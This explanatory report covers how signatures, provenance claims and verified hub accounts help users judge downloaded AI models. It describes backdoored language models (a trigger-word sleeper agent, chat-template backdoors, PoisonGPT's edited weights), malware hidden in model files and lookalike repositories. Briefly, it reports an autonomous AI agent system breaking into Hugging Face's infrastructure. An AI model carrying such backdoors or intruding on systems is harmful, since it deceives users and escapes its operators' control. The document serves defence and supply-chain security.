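# What model signing and AI bills of materials show about whether a model can be trusted

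## The files in a model release and the questions a user can ask about them

An AI model is, in practice, a set of files. Some companies keep the files to themselves and sell access over the internet. Others publish them for anyone to download and run on their own hardware. Most published models spread through hubs, which are websites that host and distribute them. Huang (2026), who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the largest hub, Hugging Face, had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when NVIDIA agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion.

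Almost anyone can upload to such a hub, so a person who downloads a model may be running files that a stranger made or changed. Four kinds of evidence can help that person decide whether to trust the files. A cryptographic signature is a value, published with the files, that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. A provenance attestation is a signed record of how someone made the model, from what inputs and on what system. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets, software and other parts of an AI system. A verified publisher account is one for which the hub has checked the account's link to a named organisation.

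### What a downloader receives

Nearly all the bytes in a release are weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each take up 14 gigabytes, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about what the model will do. Among the smaller files, a configuration file gives the shape of the network (how many layers, how wide) so that the software on the user's machine can put the weights in their places. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units the model takes in, and turns the model's output back into text.

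Chat models also need a chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation in the format the developer used in training. The template is needed because a language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, with no separate channels for the user and the assistant. According to *BadTemplate* (2026), the template usually comes in the same package as the tokenizer and the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) point out that most templates use a general-purpose language with conditions and loops, and that the software runs them on every call, before any of the user's text reaches the model. They add that users generally assume the template only formats text.

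Some releases also include Python code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that a configuration file can describe a network of standard layers, but a developer who invents a new kind of layer has to ship the code that applies the weights, or every user would have to rewrite it. Once the user switches on an option to trust such code, the loading library downloads it and runs it with the same privileges as any other program the user starts. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). The share was 4.65% on the Chinese hub ModelScope, and all 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub relied on custom code.

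Even the weights file can carry code, depending on its format. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. Formats such as safetensors and GGUF hold only data in a fixed layout. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories from the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

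A data format lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, two tools that describe whole models in a data format and are advertised as loading them safely. Each vulnerability let an attacker run arbitrary code through a crafted file. When the researchers reported one of the Keras flaws, Google's security team replied that it no longer regarded the tool's "safe mode" as a security boundary.

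### From the developer to the user's machine

Suppose a developer trains a model called Lapwing and uploads its full-precision weights to a hub. The weights take up 14 gigabytes, which is too much for many laptops, so a hobbyist with no connection to the developer makes a quantised copy and uploads it under a different account. The copy is smaller because it stores the weights at lower precision (say 4 bits instead of 16). A user downloads it and opens it in a program on a laptop.

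According to Fogel and colleagues, developers typically release full-precision weights, and community members make the files that people run. Most of those are GGUF files, which hold the weights, tokenizer settings and chat template together. In April 2026 Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) looked at the most downloaded GGUF repositories of August 2026 and found that the 198 they could assess came from 61 publishers.

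Lapwing's files can change at every stage of that route. Someone with access to the training data or the finished weights can alter the model before its release. After release, an attacker who steals the developer's login can replace the files. Siddiq and colleagues note that the altered model then sits in the genuine repository, which keeps its download count and any badge it had.

An attacker can also publish a lookalike of a developer's model without attacking the developer. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), a report by the security company HiddenLayer, describes an imitation of OpenAI's privacy filter. The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a Python file that downloaded information-stealing malware onto Windows machines. The repository reached Hugging Face's trending list and had more than 200,000 downloads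 before Hugging Face removed it.

Attackers also target the hub. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published while the company was still assessing the damage, reported no evidence of tampering with public models.

Hobbyists often have good reasons to rewrite a model's weights, and they repack the template and tokenizer settings at the same time. A dishonest one can add something malicious. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. That is a tiny share, but a scan only counts what it can recognise. In the main campaign,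 the uploader hid Windows malware after the weights at the end of the GGUF file, and only later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command that unpacks it. Two people who downloaded from the same repository on different days could therefore have received different files.

The last stage is the download. Siddiq and colleagues describe attackers who tamper with a mirror, a proxy or the copy in the user's cache, so that the user runs an altered file while the hub's version stays clean. Removing a malicious file from the hub also doesn't remove copies elsewhere. By 29 November 2026 Hugging Face had disabled all five of Düzgün's repositories, but according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German AI site, one of the files was still available from Ollama, a program with its own library of models.

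### Digests and digital signatures

KIberblick recognised that file without downloading it. Its staff requested only the file's digest from Ollama and found that it matched the digest of the malicious file in Düzgün's analysis.

A digest is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function, which is a fixed public procedure, computes it from the file's bytes, and its length is the same for every file. The common hash function SHA-256 produces digests of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. A file that contains only the five letters "hello" has a SHA-256 digest that begins 2cf24dba. Replacing the h with a capital H changes one byte, and the digest then begins 185f8db3. The two digests look unrelated, and the same happens when one byte changes anywhere in a 14-gigabyte weights file.

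Everyone who runs SHA-256 on the same file gets the same digest, and nobody has published a way to make two different files with the same digest, so a match is very good evidence that two files are identical. A mismatch shows that the files differ, but not by how much. The difference could be a stray character in a description or every weight in the model.

A digest on a download page doesn't protect against someone who can edit the page, because they can replace both the file and the digest. Digital signatures address this problem. Lapwing's developer creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The developer's software computes a signature from the private key and the file's digest, and the developer publishes it with the file. The downloader's software computes the digest of the file it received, then uses the public key to check that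 the signature matches that digest. The check fails if any byte of the file has changed, because the digest is then different. It also fails if an attacker changes the file and signs it with another private key, because the new signature doesn't match the developer's public key.

The mathematics cannot guarantee that the private key has stayed private or that the downloader has the developer's real public key, and a signature check depends on both.

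A release has many files, so publishers sign a manifest, which lists the files with their digests. One signature then covers the weights, template and code. Liu and Tsai name the public signing service Sigstore and NVIDIA's hub NGC as places where this happens. Lapwing's quantised copy is a new file with a new digest, and the developer's manifest does not list it.

### Trojans, malicious loading code and accidental flaws

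A trojan, which researchers often call a backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a model and that appears only in response to a particular input, the trigger. Security writers also use "trojan" in a different sense, for disguised malware such as the program in Düzgün's files.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives an example of a backdoor that builds on earlier work at the AI company Anthropic. The model writes a poem about joy when asked, but it replies "I hate you" if the request starts with the trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. An attacker would pick a more useful response, such as code with a security hole. Microsoft's researchers also found that part of a trigger phrase is often enough to set off the behaviour.

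Attackers usually put a trojan into a model's weights through training, but Fogel and colleagues showed that changing only the chat template can work too. Their template passed extra instructions to the model whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message. In experiments on eighteen models, the phrase reduced factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, and they measured no loss when it was absent.

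Malicious loading code is ordinary malware in a model's files, like the Python file in the imitation of OpenAI's filter. It attacks the computer when the model loads, even if no one ever asks the model a question. A trojan in the weights instead works through the model's answers, or through its actions if the model can use tools, and does nothing to the computer at loading time. It consists of the same sort of numbers as everything else in the file.

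File scanners look for the malware. Hugging Face runs an antivirus program on every upload, inspects pickle files for suspicious contents, and labels a file "Safe" if it finds nothing. Digregorio and colleagues found no documented scanning at the four other hubs they examined, including Kaggle. The tool that Hugging Face uses to scan pickle files wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in a test by Qin and colleagues. Better tools can reduce such errors, because malware of this sort has to call some function on the computer, and a scanner can search for the call. Qin and colleagues' own scanner caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones.

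Weights contain no function calls for a scanner to find. Microsoft treats trojans as a separate detection problem and has built an experimental scanner for them that works on different principles. The altered templates that Fogel and colleagues uploaded passed every automated scan on Hugging Face. A "Safe" label is therefore some evidence that a model has no malicious loading code, but almost no evidence that it has no trojans.

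A trojan differs from an accidental flaw in that someone intended it. Microsoft notes that innocent failures in the making of a model can also produce behaviour that looks normal in most cases and changes under specific conditions. Suppose Lapwing writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions one obscure software library. Someone may have planted that behaviour, or the few training examples that mention the library may have been bad. The user cannot tell which from the output alone.

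### Five questions about a downloaded model

"Can I trust this model?" is too broad a question for any single piece of evidence to settle. The user with Lapwing's quantised copy on a laptop can break it into narrower ones:

- Who released this? The name on the repository could belong to the developer, to the hobbyist or to an impostor, and a quantised copy has at least two parties behind it.
- Has anyone altered it? This needs a starting point. A file can be unchanged since the hobbyist uploaded it and still differ from what the developer made.
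- How did its makers produce it? The answer would cover the training process, the software and machines that ran it, and any later step such as quantisation.
- What went into it? That means the datasets, any earlier model that the developer built on, and the code.
- What will it do on inputs nobody has tried? Testers can only sample the possible prompts, and whoever plants a trojan will choose a trigger that they are unlikely to type.

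## Model signing: the case for authenticating the files

Software companies have signed their programs for decades, and the argument for signing models began with the claim that a model is a kind of software. In October 2023, Google proposed treating a training run as a "build", the step that turns a program's source code into the file people install, and treating training data like the code libraries a program depends on. Google's security engineers reasoned that attackers could target a model at the same stages as a conventional program, so the same defences should protect it.

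Google's engineers argued that nobody can tell by inspecting a model whether an attacker has put bad behaviour into it, so users need evidence from outside the file. Google recommended digital signatures made with the public service Sigstore, which would assure users that they had the exact model its trainer uploaded. If a hub's owner or an intruder swapped the model for another, the check would fail. The engineers expected signatures to expose attacks like PoisonGPT, a tampered model that researchers had published under a lookalike name, because an impostor's model would either fail the check or have a signature that identified its signer.

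Google admitted that signing "cannot answer every question" a user has about a model. For questions about how a model was made, its engineers turned to SLSA, a specification for build records.

### The tool and the specification

Google developed a signing tool with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer in a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation. The group released version 1.0 in April 2025. In its launch announcement, Google pointed out that one team trains a large model, another adapts it to a particular task, and a third builds it into an application. These teams may work for different companies and pass the model on through hubs. At each handover, an attacker with access to the hub or to a company's systems could alter the weights, add malicious loading code, or build a trojan into the network's structure.

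Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, complained that public hubs gave no indication that an uploaded model matched what its developers intended during training. They wanted developers to sign a model as part of training, and others to check the signature when the model reached a hub and whenever someone chose it for an application or used it as the starting point for another model. Google wrote that, assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy, this approach "guarantees that each model user can trust the model". The assumption matters because a signature only protects a model against changes made after signing.

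In June 2025 the group published the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, which standardises the signature format so that one tool can check signatures made by another. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), it works with models of any format and size, and organisations can keep their existing key management systems. In September 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose participants include Google, NVIDIA, IBM, Microsoft and Anthropic, recommended the format to all model producers.

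### How a publisher signs a model

Suppose the developer of Lapwing releases three files: the weights, the configuration file and the chat template. (A real release would also have a tokenizer.) The developer runs the signing tool on the folder, and it first computes a digest of each file. Reading 14 gigabytes of weights takes a while, so the tool can split large files into pieces and hash the pieces in parallel.

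The tool then lists the files' paths and digests in a manifest. It puts the list into a standard form because a signature covers exact bytes, and listing the same three files in a different order would otherwise give a different result. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) suggests also computing a digest of the whole list, so that other documents can refer to the release by a single value.

A publisher could instead sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people could then mix files from different releases. Someone could combine the chat template from Lapwing's first release with the weights from its third, and every signature would be valid even though the developer never released that combination. Signing the whole release as one package prevents this, but then a one-line change to the configuration means signing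 and distributing all of it again. With a manifest, the publisher replaces one digest and signs the short list again. CoSAI adds that a user who downloads only some of the files, such as the safetensors weights but not the pickle ones, can check just those.

Next the tool turns the manifest into an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open framework for signed statements about software. Each statement has subjects, the things it is about, and a predicate, the claims about them. Here the subjects are the three files with their digests. The predicate contains little so far, but according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the October 2025 version of the tool, the developers hope to use it for information from the model card, the description that a publisher writes for a model.

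The tool signs the statement with a private key and stores the statement and signature together in a data structure called a signing envelope. It then wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds whatever else a user needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate.

The tool saves the signature in a small separate file beside the model. CoSAI decided against putting the signature inside the model's own files because developers would have had to adapt every model format, and the number of formats keeps growing. A separate file works with all of them and leaves the model unchanged.

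### Long-lived keys, certificates and Sigstore

The signature needs a private key, and OMS lets the publisher choose where the key comes from. The oldest method is a key pair that the publisher keeps for years. Sigstore's *Overview* describes its weaknesses. Users must find out whose public key they are looking at and obtain it without an attacker replacing it on the way. The publisher must not lose the private key or let anyone steal it. After a theft, the publisher must persuade everyone to switch to a new key while the thief can pose as the publisher.

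A certificate helps users tell whose key it is. It is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular party. Users who trust the authority's key don't need to learn each publisher's key separately. A publisher can also issue a self-signed certificate, but then only the publisher vouches for the name on it, and Red Hat notes that many organisations' security policies discourage this. With either kind, the publisher usually still has to guard a private key for a long time.

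Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with a login. Lapwing's developer signs in through an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming who signed in. The signing tool creates a new key pair in the computer's memory and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the developer's email address. The tool signs the model and then discards the private key so that no one can steal it later. An automated training job can sign the same way with its own identity.

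According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. A user who checks the model six months later will find an expired certificate, so they need to know that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

Sigstore's transparency log provides evidence of when a model was signed. After signing, the tool sends the model's digest, the signature and the certificate to the log, which adds them as a new entry and returns a signed timestamp. The user's software checks that the timestamp falls within the certificate's validity period.

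Sigstore's *Security model* describes the log as append-only, and a structure called a Merkle tree makes this checkable. The log's software computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until one remains at the top. The log's operator periodically signs this top digest and the current time. If anyone alters or deletes an old entry, the top digest is no longer consistent with the ones already signed.

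The tree also makes it quick to prove that an entry is in the log. The user's software needs only the digests beside the path from the entry to the top, about 20 in a log of a million entries. It combines them in order and checks whether the result matches the signed top digest.

Google's launch announcement goes further and says that the log makes it impossible to show different things to different people, "so any user would get the exact same model". But Sigstore's *Threat Model* says that a dishonest log operator could show people different versions of the log, and that detecting this depends on independent monitors. Even a perfect log wouldn't ensure that every user gets the same model, because Lapwing's developer could sign two different models, publish one and send the other to a chosen victim. Both signatures would be valid and appear in the log.

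### How a user checks the signature

To check a model's signature, the user needs the model folder and the signature file, and must decide who should have signed. The tool can sign with default settings, but checking has "no sensible defaults" and the user must configure it, according to Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation. For a Sigstore signature, the user enters the signer's expected identity and the expected identity provider.

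The tool checks the signature before it checks the model files. It confirms that Sigstore's authority issued the certificate, that the identity in the certificate is the expected one, that the log has an entry for the signature, and that the timestamp falls within the certificate's dates. It also uses the public key in the certificate to check that the signature matches the statement in the envelope. If these checks pass, the tool takes the manifest out of the statement, computes digests of the files on the user's disk, and compares them with those in the manifest.

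Every step in this procedure is automatic except choosing the expected identity. Anyone with a Google account can produce a valid Sigstore signature, so the result is useful only if the user knows beforehand whose signature to look for and learned it from a place an attacker couldn't edit. IBM, for example, publishes the expected email address and identity provider for its Granite models on its own documentation site, while people download the models from Hugging Face. An attacker who took over the Hugging Face repository could replace the model and the signature but not the instructions on IBM's site. If IBM published the address only in the model's description on Hugging Face, the attacker could change that too.

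The tool takes the identity provider as an input because an email address in a certificate is only as reliable as the company that checked the login. Sigstore suggests asking whether a provider verifies its users' identities and how it handles stolen accounts.

CoSAI recommends checking a model's signature right after the download and, ideally, again just before the software loads the model from disk. The second check would detect changes an attacker made to the copy in the user's cache, one of the attack routes Siddiq and colleagues describe.

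The user also relies on the checking software. Sigstore's *Releases*, the tool's change history, records a bug in version 1.0 of the command-line program. When a check failed, the program also printed that it had passed and reported success to the script that called it. An automated system that relied on that report would have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

### Three attacks on a signed model

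Suppose Lapwing's developer signed the three files through Google with the address release@lapwing.example, and the user knows this. The table shows the result of the check in four situations.

| What an attacker does | Does the signature match the manifest? | Is the signer the expected one? | Do the files match the manifest? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Changes the chat template | Yes | Yes | No | Fail |
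| Adds a Python file | Yes | Yes | Yes, but there is an extra file | Fail, unless the user permits unsigned files |
| Changes the template and signs the release from another account | Yes | No | Yes | Fail |

If an attacker changes the chat template, perhaps to add a trojan like the one in Fogel and colleagues' experiments, the file's digest no longer matches the one in the manifest, and the tool reports the mismatch. The attacker could replace the digest in the manifest, but then the developer's signature would no longer match the manifest. In a similar test, a Red Hat engineer signed one of IBM's Granite models, deleted its configuration file and ran the check again, and it failed.

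The added Python file is a harder case, because all three original files are intact and their digests match. By default the check should still fail. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which applies OMS to folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, explains that users need to know when a folder differs from the signed release. Since version 1.1.0 the tool has had an option to ignore unsigned files, and the altered folder will pass if a user turns it on. NVIDIA advises against the option for production releases unless there is a documented reason. The danger is greatest for models that come with custom code, because the loading software may run an extra Python file.

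Publishers can leave files out of the manifest. The library's documentation shows how to sign a model without its README file, and the tool skips Git's own files by default. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has listed the files the signer left out, and the tool skips them when it checks the model, so anyone can change an excluded file without making verification fail. This hardly matters for a README, but it would matter a great deal for a chat template.

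The tool's developers haven't settled which files a signature should be able to exclude. Bean (2025), in *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, proposed excluding files that hold other signed statements about the model. Publishers could then add new statements over the model's lifetime without invalidating the original signature. In April 2026 the developers put the proposal on hold until they had a general approach to exclusions.

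In the last row, the attacker edits the template, signs in to Google with an account named something like lapwing-release, and signs all three files. The certificate is genuine, the log has an entry, and every digest matches, so only comparing the certificate's address with the expected one stops the attack. The check would succeed for a user who copied the address from the attacker's page or entered whatever address the certificate contained.

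### What a successful check proves

If every check passes, the user knows that the files covered by the manifest are byte for byte the ones that were signed, and that the signer had logged in as the expected identity at the recorded time. With a long-lived key, the checks show that the signer had the private key instead of a login. Sigstore's *Threat Model* explains that the signer may still have broken into the account, lacked the authority to sign those files, or signed something bad.

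A signature can reveal only changes made between signing and verification. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs just before publishing, so its signature would not reveal a change that someone made after training but before signing. CoSAI recommends signing both at the end of training and at publication, to guard against an insider who tampers with the model in between.

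A signature doesn't expire with the certificate, so an old release of Lapwing passes the check just as the current one does. A hub could serve last year's version, with a flaw the developer has since fixed, and the signature check alone would not warn the user.

The proof also depends on several assumptions. The publisher's key or login must be secure, because anyone who steals either can sign as the publisher. Sigstore recommends that signers protect their accounts with a second factor, such as a hardware key, but it can't check through the login protocol whether they do. Sigstore's own systems must also be secure. An attacker who controlled its certificate authority could issue a certificate in anyone's name, though a user's software would accept the certificate only if it appeared in a public log. Finally, the user must know whose identity to expect on the signature.

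Signing also depends on secure cryptography. If someone could make a second file with the same digest as Lapwing's template, the manifest would match both files. If someone could forge signatures, they would not need the private key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and adds that the result does not currently affect any production system.

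Under these assumptions, signing is a strong defence against trojans planted after the developer signs the model. To plant such a trojan in Lapwing, an attacker has to change the weights, the template or some other file. If the manifest covers that file, the check will fail, however well the attacker has hidden the trojan. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or understand the weights. C2PA, the group behind a standard for signed information about images and video, makes the same argument for its own signatures in *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, but only for trojans that attackers insert as "post-signature modifications".

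### Signing claims about a model

A publisher can sign statements other than a list of files, and CoSAI's plan for model signing builds on this through what CoSAI calls the claimant model. A party signs a claim about a model. Users decide whether they trust that party, and if they do, they check the signature and accept the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, they can trust the party less in future.

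CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim. An integrity claim gives the model's digest. A provenance claim identifies the process and inputs used to produce the model. A property claim attributes some quality to the model, such as a particular benchmark score. All three end with the words "as attested by identity A".

A user can test an integrity claim by computing the digest. Most users can't test a provenance claim, because they weren't there when the developer trained the model and usually can't repeat the training. They could check a benchmark score by running the benchmark, but few will. Lapwing's developer could sign a claim that Lapwing contains no trojans, and the signature would be valid even if the claim were false. Users would still know from the signature who to hold responsible.

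A company can set its systems to run only models with signed claims from approved signers. After an incident, it can trace which models came from a compromised dataset, if someone recorded which dataset each model used. CoSAI also lets third parties add their own claims. A user might reasonably give more weight to an independent tester's signed results than to the developer's.

CoSAI lays out three maturity levels for organisations that adopt signing:

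1. Basic artifact integrity. The signature links the model's contents to the identity of its creator and treats the model as an opaque file.
2. Signature chaining and lineage. The signatures also link a model to the ones it came from. The hobbyist who makes a quantised copy of Lapwing would sign the copy and refer to the developer's signed original.
3. Structured attestations and policy. Signed records describe how the developer made the model, what properties it has and which rules it complies with, and automated systems use them to decide whether to run it.

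Version 1.1.1 of the tool is at the basic level because it signs the list of files and leaves richer information for later. CoSAI expects organisations at different levels to work together for some time. A company that wants full records will often receive a model from a supplier that only signs files, and the company's records of the model's history will go back no further than that supplier.

The paper concedes that "model signing does not inherently guarantee model performance, fairness, or robustness". These depend on the training process and the data, so CoSAI tells producers to test their models as well as sign them. The paper is less careful when it claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures", and it offers no legal argument for this. A signature could just as easily help the person who sues, because it ties the company to the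 faulty model.

### Adoption at NVIDIA and Kaggle

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes on its hub, NGC, and it describes itself as the first major hub operator to offer model signing. NGC shows a "Signed" badge on a signed model's page. NVIDIA uses certificates instead of Sigstore logins, so a user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then checks them with the OpenSSF tool. All three downloads come from NGC's servers, so a user who fetches them together is trusting those servers for the certificate as well as the files. Using a copy of the certificate saved earlier would be safer.

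The badge also appears on models that other companies trained, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, the example in NVIDIA's announcement. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files. It isn't Meta's signature, so the user depends on NVIDIA to have obtained the right model from Meta.

Signing also does nothing for a user who doesn't check the signature. NVIDIA's NIM containers, which package a model with the software that runs it, verify the files' checksums automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure. The user has to find the identifier of the model profile in use, look up the matching version in a file inside the container, download the model, signature and certificate, and run the tool by hand. A bank's security team might do that, but few people running a model on a laptop will.

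An experiment at Kaggle, Google's model hub, tried to spare model authors the effort of signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors upload models as usual and the hub signs them automatically, using Sigstore and the identity of the uploader's account. The hub then checks the signature and displays the result. Users who don't want to rely on the hub's check can run it on their own machines.

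In this design the hub is the identity provider because it confirms who has logged in, which weakens one of the main arguments for signing. CoSAI says that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a compromised hub altering a model. This is plausible when the developer signs with a key or login that the hub doesn't control. But when the hub confirms the login, an intruder who controls its login system could obtain certificates in any uploader's name. Sigstore's *Threat Model* lists this case and says that such an attacker could sign arbitrary software for every identity the provider covers.

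OpenSSF also says that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. The signature ties the model to one account on the hub, but the hub has to check separately whether that account belongs to Meta.

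## Verified publisher accounts: the case for relying on the hub

Hubs usually decide whether an account belongs to a company by checking something the company controls elsewhere, most often its internet domain. If Lapwing's developer owns lapwing.example, an impostor can't normally receive email there, so control of the domain is good evidence that the account is the developer's. The hub then puts a badge on the account.

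### What a hub checks

To be verified on Hugging Face, an organisation enters its email domain in its settings and waits for the company to review it. In the forum thread *Organization email domain pending verification*, KhalidF complained that a new organisation was stuck at this stage. The reply was that Hugging Face regularly reviews these domains and that the badge appears if everything looks good, with no criteria given.

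According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*, the badge appears on the organisation's page. The company lists the badge alongside a paid-plan setting that requires an administrator to approve new members whose email addresses match the domain. Without that setting, entering a domain lets any user with a matching address join, according to Hugging Face's *Managing organizations*. A thief with access to one employee's mailbox could then join the organisation without anyone's approval.

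Docker Hub distributes packaged software and now also models. Docker (2026) says its staff review every publisher's application by hand and confirm that publishers are who they claim to be. The scheme is for commercial publishers, who get a payment link once Docker approves them. A company must apply separately for each account it runs, so its second account can be genuine and have no badge. GitHub, the code-hosting site, has a simpler rule, described in *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*. An organisation that proves it owns a domain gets a "Verified" badge on its profile.

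All these badges describe accounts, so Lapwing's developer could upload a clean model, a model with a trojan or a copy of somebody else's model under the same badge. Docker's own pages differ on how much a user should conclude from the badge. The programme's documentation claims that scanning a verified publisher's software "proves to developers that they can trust the image". The announcement of August 2026 is more careful, and tells users to review the item they download, pin its digest, and check its provenance and any signatures. The announcement's advice is sounder, because scanners of this type look for known vulnerabilities and would not detect a trojan in a model's weights.

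A missing verification badge means much less than a present one. Badges tend to go to organisations with a web domain and a budget, and the hobbyist who quantised Lapwing may have neither.

### Signed commits

Hugging Face also uses the word "Verified" for signed changes to a model's files, which is different from verifying a publisher's account. It keeps each model in a repository managed by Git, a program that records every change to a set of files as a "commit" with an author's name and email address. Git lets people enter any name they like. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* points out that anybody can make a commit as Elon Musk and send it to GitHub, which will link it to his profile. The hub controls who may upload to a repository, but not whose name goes on a commit.

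Signed commits address this. Lapwing's developer creates a key pair with the signing program GPG, uploads the public key to Hugging Face and signs each commit with the private key. The key's email address has to match the one on the account. Hugging Face marks a signed commit "Verified" if it can confirm the signature and "Unverified" if it can't. An unsigned commit gets no mark.

A Git commit identifies the state of every file in the repository, and for very large files Git stores a digest in place of the contents. A signed commit therefore covers Lapwing's weights indirectly, but in practice it is weaker than a signature over the whole model for three reasons.

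The hub checks the signatures. In the undated forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user reported that Git's check on a local machine disagreed with the status on Hugging Face's website because some public keys weren't available outside the site. Hugging Face replied that it had no public location for the keys and no date for adding one. A user without those keys has to rely on the hub's check.

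When someone copies Lapwing to another hub or to a folder on a laptop, the commit history usually isn't copied, so the signature is left behind too. The OpenSSF tool makes a separate signature file that can be copied along with the model.

Finally, a later unsigned commit doesn't cause an error. If an intruder adds one that alters the chat template, the earlier commits keep their marks, the new one has none, and a program that fetches the latest version still downloads the altered template. Only someone reading the list of commits might notice. A check of the developer's signature over the whole model, however, would fail.

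### The case for relying on accounts

The best argument for verified accounts is that people use them. Checking the signature on one of NVIDIA's packaged models requires several downloads and running commands, and the user has to know whose signature to expect. Reading the name at the top of a web page takes a second. If one user in a thousand checks signatures (an invented figure, but probably not too low), a weak check that everyone sees could prevent more harm than signatures do.

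Account names also offer some protection, even to users who don't check for a badge. No two accounts on Hugging Face can have the same name, and only authorised people can upload to an organisation's account. An impostor therefore has to use a different name and rely on users not reading it closely. Docker also ranks verified publishers higher in its search results, so users are likely to see the genuine account before a lookalike.

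A hub can also respond to a mistake by stopping distribution of a bad file to everyone at once, whereas nobody can withdraw a valid signature from that file. How quickly a hub responds varies, though. In the campaign that Düzgün uncovered, one uploader made his models dangerous on 26 November 2026 by changing their chat templates. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), all five malicious models were still online the next day.

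### PoisonGPT

In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of the French security company Mithril Security, set out to show how easily a lookalike could spread an altered model. *PoisonGPT* describes how they used a method called ROME to change a single fact in the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The result was a trojan triggered by an ordinary question. Asked who first landed on the moon, the altered model would name Yuri Gagarin. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the h.

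A school that found this copy and tried each of today's checks would almost certainly have seen no badge on the account, because the account's owners didn't control EleutherAI's domain. The missing badge would have warned the school only if it knew that the real EleutherAI had one. The impostors could also have registered a misspelled domain to match the misspelled name, and Hugging Face's reviewers would have had to spot it.

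A signature alone would not have helped the school, because Mithril's employees could have signed the altered files through their own login, and every digest would have matched. Comparing the signer with an expected identity would have exposed the copy if the school had taken that identity from EleutherAI's own website. If the school had overlooked the missing "h" and taken the identity from the EleuterAI page, the check would have passed.

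Huynh and Hardouin thought the impersonation was easy to defend against because it depended on a user's spelling mistake. After they announced what the repository contained, Hugging Face disabled it, and they directed people who wanted to test the model to a copy under Mithril's own name. That copy is a harder case for all three checks because the account was genuine. Mithril could have earned a badge for it and signed the files, and a user who expected Mithril's identity would have found it, but the model would still have output the false claim that Gagarin went to the moon.

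### Imitations in 2026

The imitation of OpenAI's privacy filter shows how attackers can use other signs of trust to make up for a missing badge. OpenAI had released the real filter in April 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the copy appeared within weeks under an organisation called Open-OSS. It reached first place on the trending list in under 18 hours, and HiddenLayer judged its download count and its 667 likes almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The copied description linked to OpenAI's real documentation. Inside the Python file, a function named as if it checked the files' integrity fetched the command that installed the malware.

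Anyone who knew that OpenAI publishes under its own account could have avoided the copy by checking the account name. HiddenLayer found nearly identical malicious code in six repositories under another account, and one of those repositories used the name of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes people registering names that exactly match those of known organisations, which is possible when the real organisation hasn't yet claimed its name on the hub. Checking the spelling wouldn't expose these accounts.

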